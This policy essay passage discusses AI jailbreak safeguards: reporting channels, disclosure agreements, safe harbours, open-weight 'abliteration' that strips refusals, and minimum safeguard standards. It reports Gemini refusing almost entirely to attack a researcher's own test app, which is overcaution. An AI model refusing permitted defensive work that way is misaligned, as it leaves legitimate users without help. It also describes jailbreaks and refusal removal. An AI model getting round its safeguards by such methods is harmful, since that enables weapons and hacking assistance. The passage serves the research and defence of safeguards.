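Strict blocking can deprive defenders of a tool without taking it away from attackers. Notebookcheck reports a small test by Kasra Rahjerdi, a security researcher who built a deliberately vulnerable app and asked more than a dozen models to break into it. GPT-5.5 succeeded in seven of ten runs. DeepSeek V4 Pro, which anyone can download, also solved the challenge, for 62 cents an attempt. Gemini refused almost entirely, even though the app was Rahjerdi's own.

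The test covered one flaw in one app, so it doesn't show how much strict blocking slows down real defensive work. But together with the false alarms from Fable 5's June classifier, it is some evidence that the conflict is real. A legal ban on every bypass would worsen the conflict, because the safest way to comply would be to block the whole subject.

Developers can ease the conflict by giving verified defenders looser safeguards, as Anthropic does. The main difficulty is deciding who qualifies. A large bank can easily prove its identity, but a volunteer who maintains widely used free software may have no employer to vouch for them. A law that makes verified access the normal route for security work should also set a time limit for decisions and allow appeals.

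Verifying a person's identity doesn't show that they have permission to attack a particular system. For websites, a developer could ask the customer to prove control of the site's address, as companies that issue security certificates already do. Developers would still need to monitor verified accounts, since Anthropic says some attempted misuse it has seen involved credentials stolen from business customers.

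### Reporting a jailbreak

Looking for jailbreaks usually breaks a developer's terms of use, and the developer may close the accounts of people who do it. Stanford's institute for human-centred AI (HAI) argues that these terms in effect threaten safety researchers with bans or even legal action. More than 350 researchers and advocates signed an open letter in March 2024 asking for protection. In the talk *A Safe Harbor for AI Evaluation & Red Teaming*, Shayne Longpre, who helped write the letter, said that researchers without connections to the leading companies feared losing their accounts, as some already had, and worried about their chances of getting jobs at those companies. This evidence is testimony, and nobody knows how many jailbreaks go unreported because of these fears.

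A researcher who wants to report a jailbreak may have nowhere to send it. Barton-Cooper and Gleave found that OpenAI and Anthropic were the only frontier developers with definite routes for reporting jailbreaks. Google, Meta and SpaceXAI, the developer of Grok, exclude jailbreaks from their programmes for reporting security flaws. In October 2025 Barton-Cooper emailed the Grok developer's safety address about a universal jailbreak, with redacted evidence that it produced instructions for a chemical weapon, and got only an automated reply. Google argues that security-flaw programmes are the wrong tool for jailbreaks because jailbreaks take long, cross-disciplinary work to fix. Barton-Cooper and Gleave reply that some methods can block a whole class of jailbreaks from a few examples.

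Bug bounties, which pay for reports of flaws, help security, but their restrictions can also hinder it. OpenAI and Anthropic accept reports of jailbreaks involving chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons only from approved participants who sign a non-disclosure agreement. The agreement can cover a jailbreak even after the company has fixed it, and may stop the researcher from warning another company whose model has the same weakness. Some secrecy is necessary because publishing a working jailbreak for weapons is dangerous, but that is a poor reason to withhold it from governments and other affected developers.

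Anthropic's newer programme for cyber jailbreaks of Fable 5 is more open, but it pays nothing. Anyone can submit a report without signing a non-disclosure agreement, publish the finding after agreeing on the timing, and tell other companies.

Barton-Cooper and Gleave ask developers for four changes:

- Non-disclosure agreements should cover harmful outputs and full prompts, but allow a general description after the repair or a set period, and reports to governments and other affected companies.
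- Developers should publish their criteria for severity and ideally let an independent expert hear appeals.
- Reporting channels should stay open all year and cover many kinds of harm.
- Companies should regularly share data on jailbreaks and ways to fix them.

In the longer term, they want an independent clearing house to receive reports, grade them and notify every affected developer and relevant government body at once. It would give companies a limited time to fix a flaw before the researcher could publish, and would release statistics on how long fixes took. The CERT Coordination Center at Carnegie Mellon University has done much the same for ordinary software since 1988.

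A first version of such a system now exists. *FLARE-AI* (2026) audited 12 existing reporting systems and found that reports rarely reach everyone who needs them. The project's tool sends one report to several recipients, but only a few organisations had agreed to receive reports when it launched, according to Zhu, Ghosh and Longpre's *AI Needs a Better Way to Report Flaws, So We Built One* (2026). Carnegie Mellon University says that staff at the CERT centre will review the reports they receive and arrange disclosure where warranted.

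Safe harbours address the legal risk, because a company that adopts one promises not to punish research that follows agreed rules. HackerOne (2026), which runs bug bounties for other companies, published a standard version for AI in January. CyberScoop compares it with the US Justice Department's promise four years earlier not to prosecute good-faith security research under the main computer-crime law. HackerOne's version is voluntary, so it protects researchers only from companies that adopt it. A law could extend the protection to research on every frontier developer's models, as the EU Code partly does for its signatories. The law would need conditions, such as prompt reporting and careful handling of dangerous output, to stop attackers from using it as an excuse.

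Liability law may discourage developers from acknowledging reports of jailbreaks. Barton-Cooper and Gleave cite legal scholars who warn that a written record of a risk could later help someone sue the developer for negligence. Lawmakers could reduce the incentive to stay silent by making the legal consequences of ignoring a report worse than those of having received one.

### Weaker models and open weights

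If a rule covers only some developers, attackers can switch to another developer's model. FAR.AI's results suggest this would have been easy in July 2026. There is no public data on how often attackers switch after a model refuses them, but some are motivated. Barton-Cooper and Gleave cite reports that the terrorist group Boko Haram trains members in jailbreaking.

Open-weight models make the problem harder to solve. Davies reported in 2025 that they were 15 times easier to compromise than closed systems. "Abliteration" alters a model's parameters to remove its tendency to refuse. The ethicist Catherine Flick told Tom's Hardware, in *AI safety legislation has a conflict-of-interest problem*, that this doesn't make a model more capable but lets it answer questions it would have refused. People can already download many abliterated models.

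Homeland Security News Wire's *Guardrails Under Test* reports a pilot benchmark by Tech Against Terrorism in which almost a third of the models' answers gave meaningful help with preparing terrorist activity. The article says the safeguards of all open-weight models can probably be removed. It suggests testing resistance to abliteration before release and extending legal duties to companies that host models for others. Duties on hosting companies would protect against attackers who rent access, because a host can run classifiers around a model whose own refusals are gone. They would not stop someone with enough hardware to run the model privately. Regulators would therefore have to judge an open-weight model's most dangerous abilities as if it had no safeguards.

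Critics suspect that the leading companies also want such rules to protect themselves from competition. Open-weight models are cheaper to use, and Tom's Hardware cites a September estimate by Mozilla that they were only a little over four months behind the best closed American models. Kristy Loke, who studies Chinese AI governance at King's College London, found the timing of calls to slow down AI development suspicious and attributed them to both safety concerns and "commercial anxiety". Max von Thun of the Open Markets Institute, which campaigns against monopolies, warned against letting the companies form a "safety cartel".

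Anthropic and OpenAI benefit if rules burden cheaper competitors. But the risk doesn't depend on their motives, and FAR.AI and Tech Against Terrorism independently found weak safeguards. The two companies also don't always want the same rules. In April 2026, OpenAI testified for a bill to limit developers' liability for mass harm, while Anthropic lobbied against it. OpenAI later withdrew its support.

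A duty to write long reports costs a small company proportionately more than a large one, even if the small company's model is harmless. A duty that applies only above a certain level of dangerous capability is fairer. A basic test like FAR.AI's random search can be cheap, though building good classifiers costs much more.

An uneven rule can still give defenders time. If attackers have to wait four months for an open-weight model to match the stronger closed model, defenders can use the closed model to find and repair flaws first. This works only if the rule lets defenders use the closed model, which the June order at first did not.

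### Duties that could help

FAR.AI's Minimal Standard for Safeguards is meant as a shared baseline. It requires reasonable, up-to-date safeguards, so that no known or easily found attack of the covered types can reliably get practical help with hacking or with chemical, biological, radiological, nuclear or explosive weapons. Timm and colleagues based it on defences that several developers already use, so companies wouldn't need a research breakthrough to comply. Raising the weakest models to this level would also leave attackers with fewer poorly protected models to exploit.

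*Introducing the AI Security Leaderboard* proposes three uses for the standard. Governments could require it when they buy AI services, use it to decide which models need closer testing, or adopt it as a common reference point in international talks. The purchasing requirement looks easiest, because a government can decline to buy a model without banning it. A minimum standard is also better suited to purchasing than to certification, since FAR.AI stresses that passing doesn't make a model secure.

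The standard would need some work before it could become law. The terms "reasonable" and "state-of-the-art" are open to dispute, and FAR.AI both wrote the standard and tests models against it. Developers could also train against the published list of techniques, although FAR.AI holds some attacks back and plans to update the list. Version 1.0 covers only static attacks, so it should be just one part of the test for a highly capable model.

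Independent testing can cover adaptive attacks. In July 2026 Illinois enacted the first US law to require outside audits of the largest frontier developers. These audits will improve security only if the auditors attack the safeguards, because checking paperwork won't reveal a jailbreak.

Incident reports could show which attacks work outside the laboratory. But most current reporting duties apply only after serious harm, so regulators learn little from near misses. A duty to report, in confidence, severe jailbreaks that nobody has yet exploited would fill that gap without giving attackers instructions.

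Ordinary software security also has deadlines. According to *Policy Pulse* (2026), the EU's Cyber Resilience Act has required manufacturers since September to report certain problems in stages, within 24 hours, 72 hours and 14 days. The US cybersecurity agency sets short deadlines for repairing flaws that it lists as known to be exploited. A similar deadline for jailbreaks would prevent developers from ignoring reports, but it could encourage them to block only the reported prompt. A better rule would require a temporary measure within days and a repair of the underlying mechanism later. Anthropic already promises to start on temporary measures for the most severe jailbreaks as soon as it has confirmed their severity.

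Indirect evidence suggests that purchasing rules can work. Large customers objected to Anthropic's 30-day storage in June, and within months the company had designed a new system with them. Those customers wanted privacy rather than resistance to jailbreaks, but governments and banks could apply the same pressure for better safeguards.

### Has any duty raised resistance?

Much of the improvement in resistance to jailbreaks came before the strongest legal duties took effect. Timm and colleagues trace the best current defences to systems Anthropic introduced in May 2025 and OpenAI in July 2025. The EU's duties for the most capable models began in August 2025, and California's law followed in January 2026. The companies may have acted partly because they expected regulation, but no law yet required these defences.

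Outside testing followed by repair has the best evidence, as with Amazon's technique and the UK institute's jailbreaks of GPT-5.6. Both cases show that developers can block a technique once someone reports it, but they are weaker evidence of general resistance, since similar jailbreaks may still work.

Improvements after testing don't always last. FAR.AI tested whether models would try to persuade people on harmful topics, such as joining extremist groups, when asked directly without a jailbreak. It sent the results to Google, OpenAI and Anthropic. *Scaling Our Impact, Accelerating Critical Research* reports that newer versions from all three made far fewer attempts, with drops of more than 50 percentage points in some cases. There was no comparison group, so the companies might have made these changes anyway. When FAR.AI tested again for *Revisiting Frontier LLMs' Attempts to Persuade on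 Extreme Topics*, GPT and Claude had improved but Gemini had got worse.

No comparable before-and-after test exists for a legal duty. The Commission has had its enforcement powers for only four months, and FAR.AI published its standard in July, so neither the powers nor the standard has had much time to affect the models now on sale.
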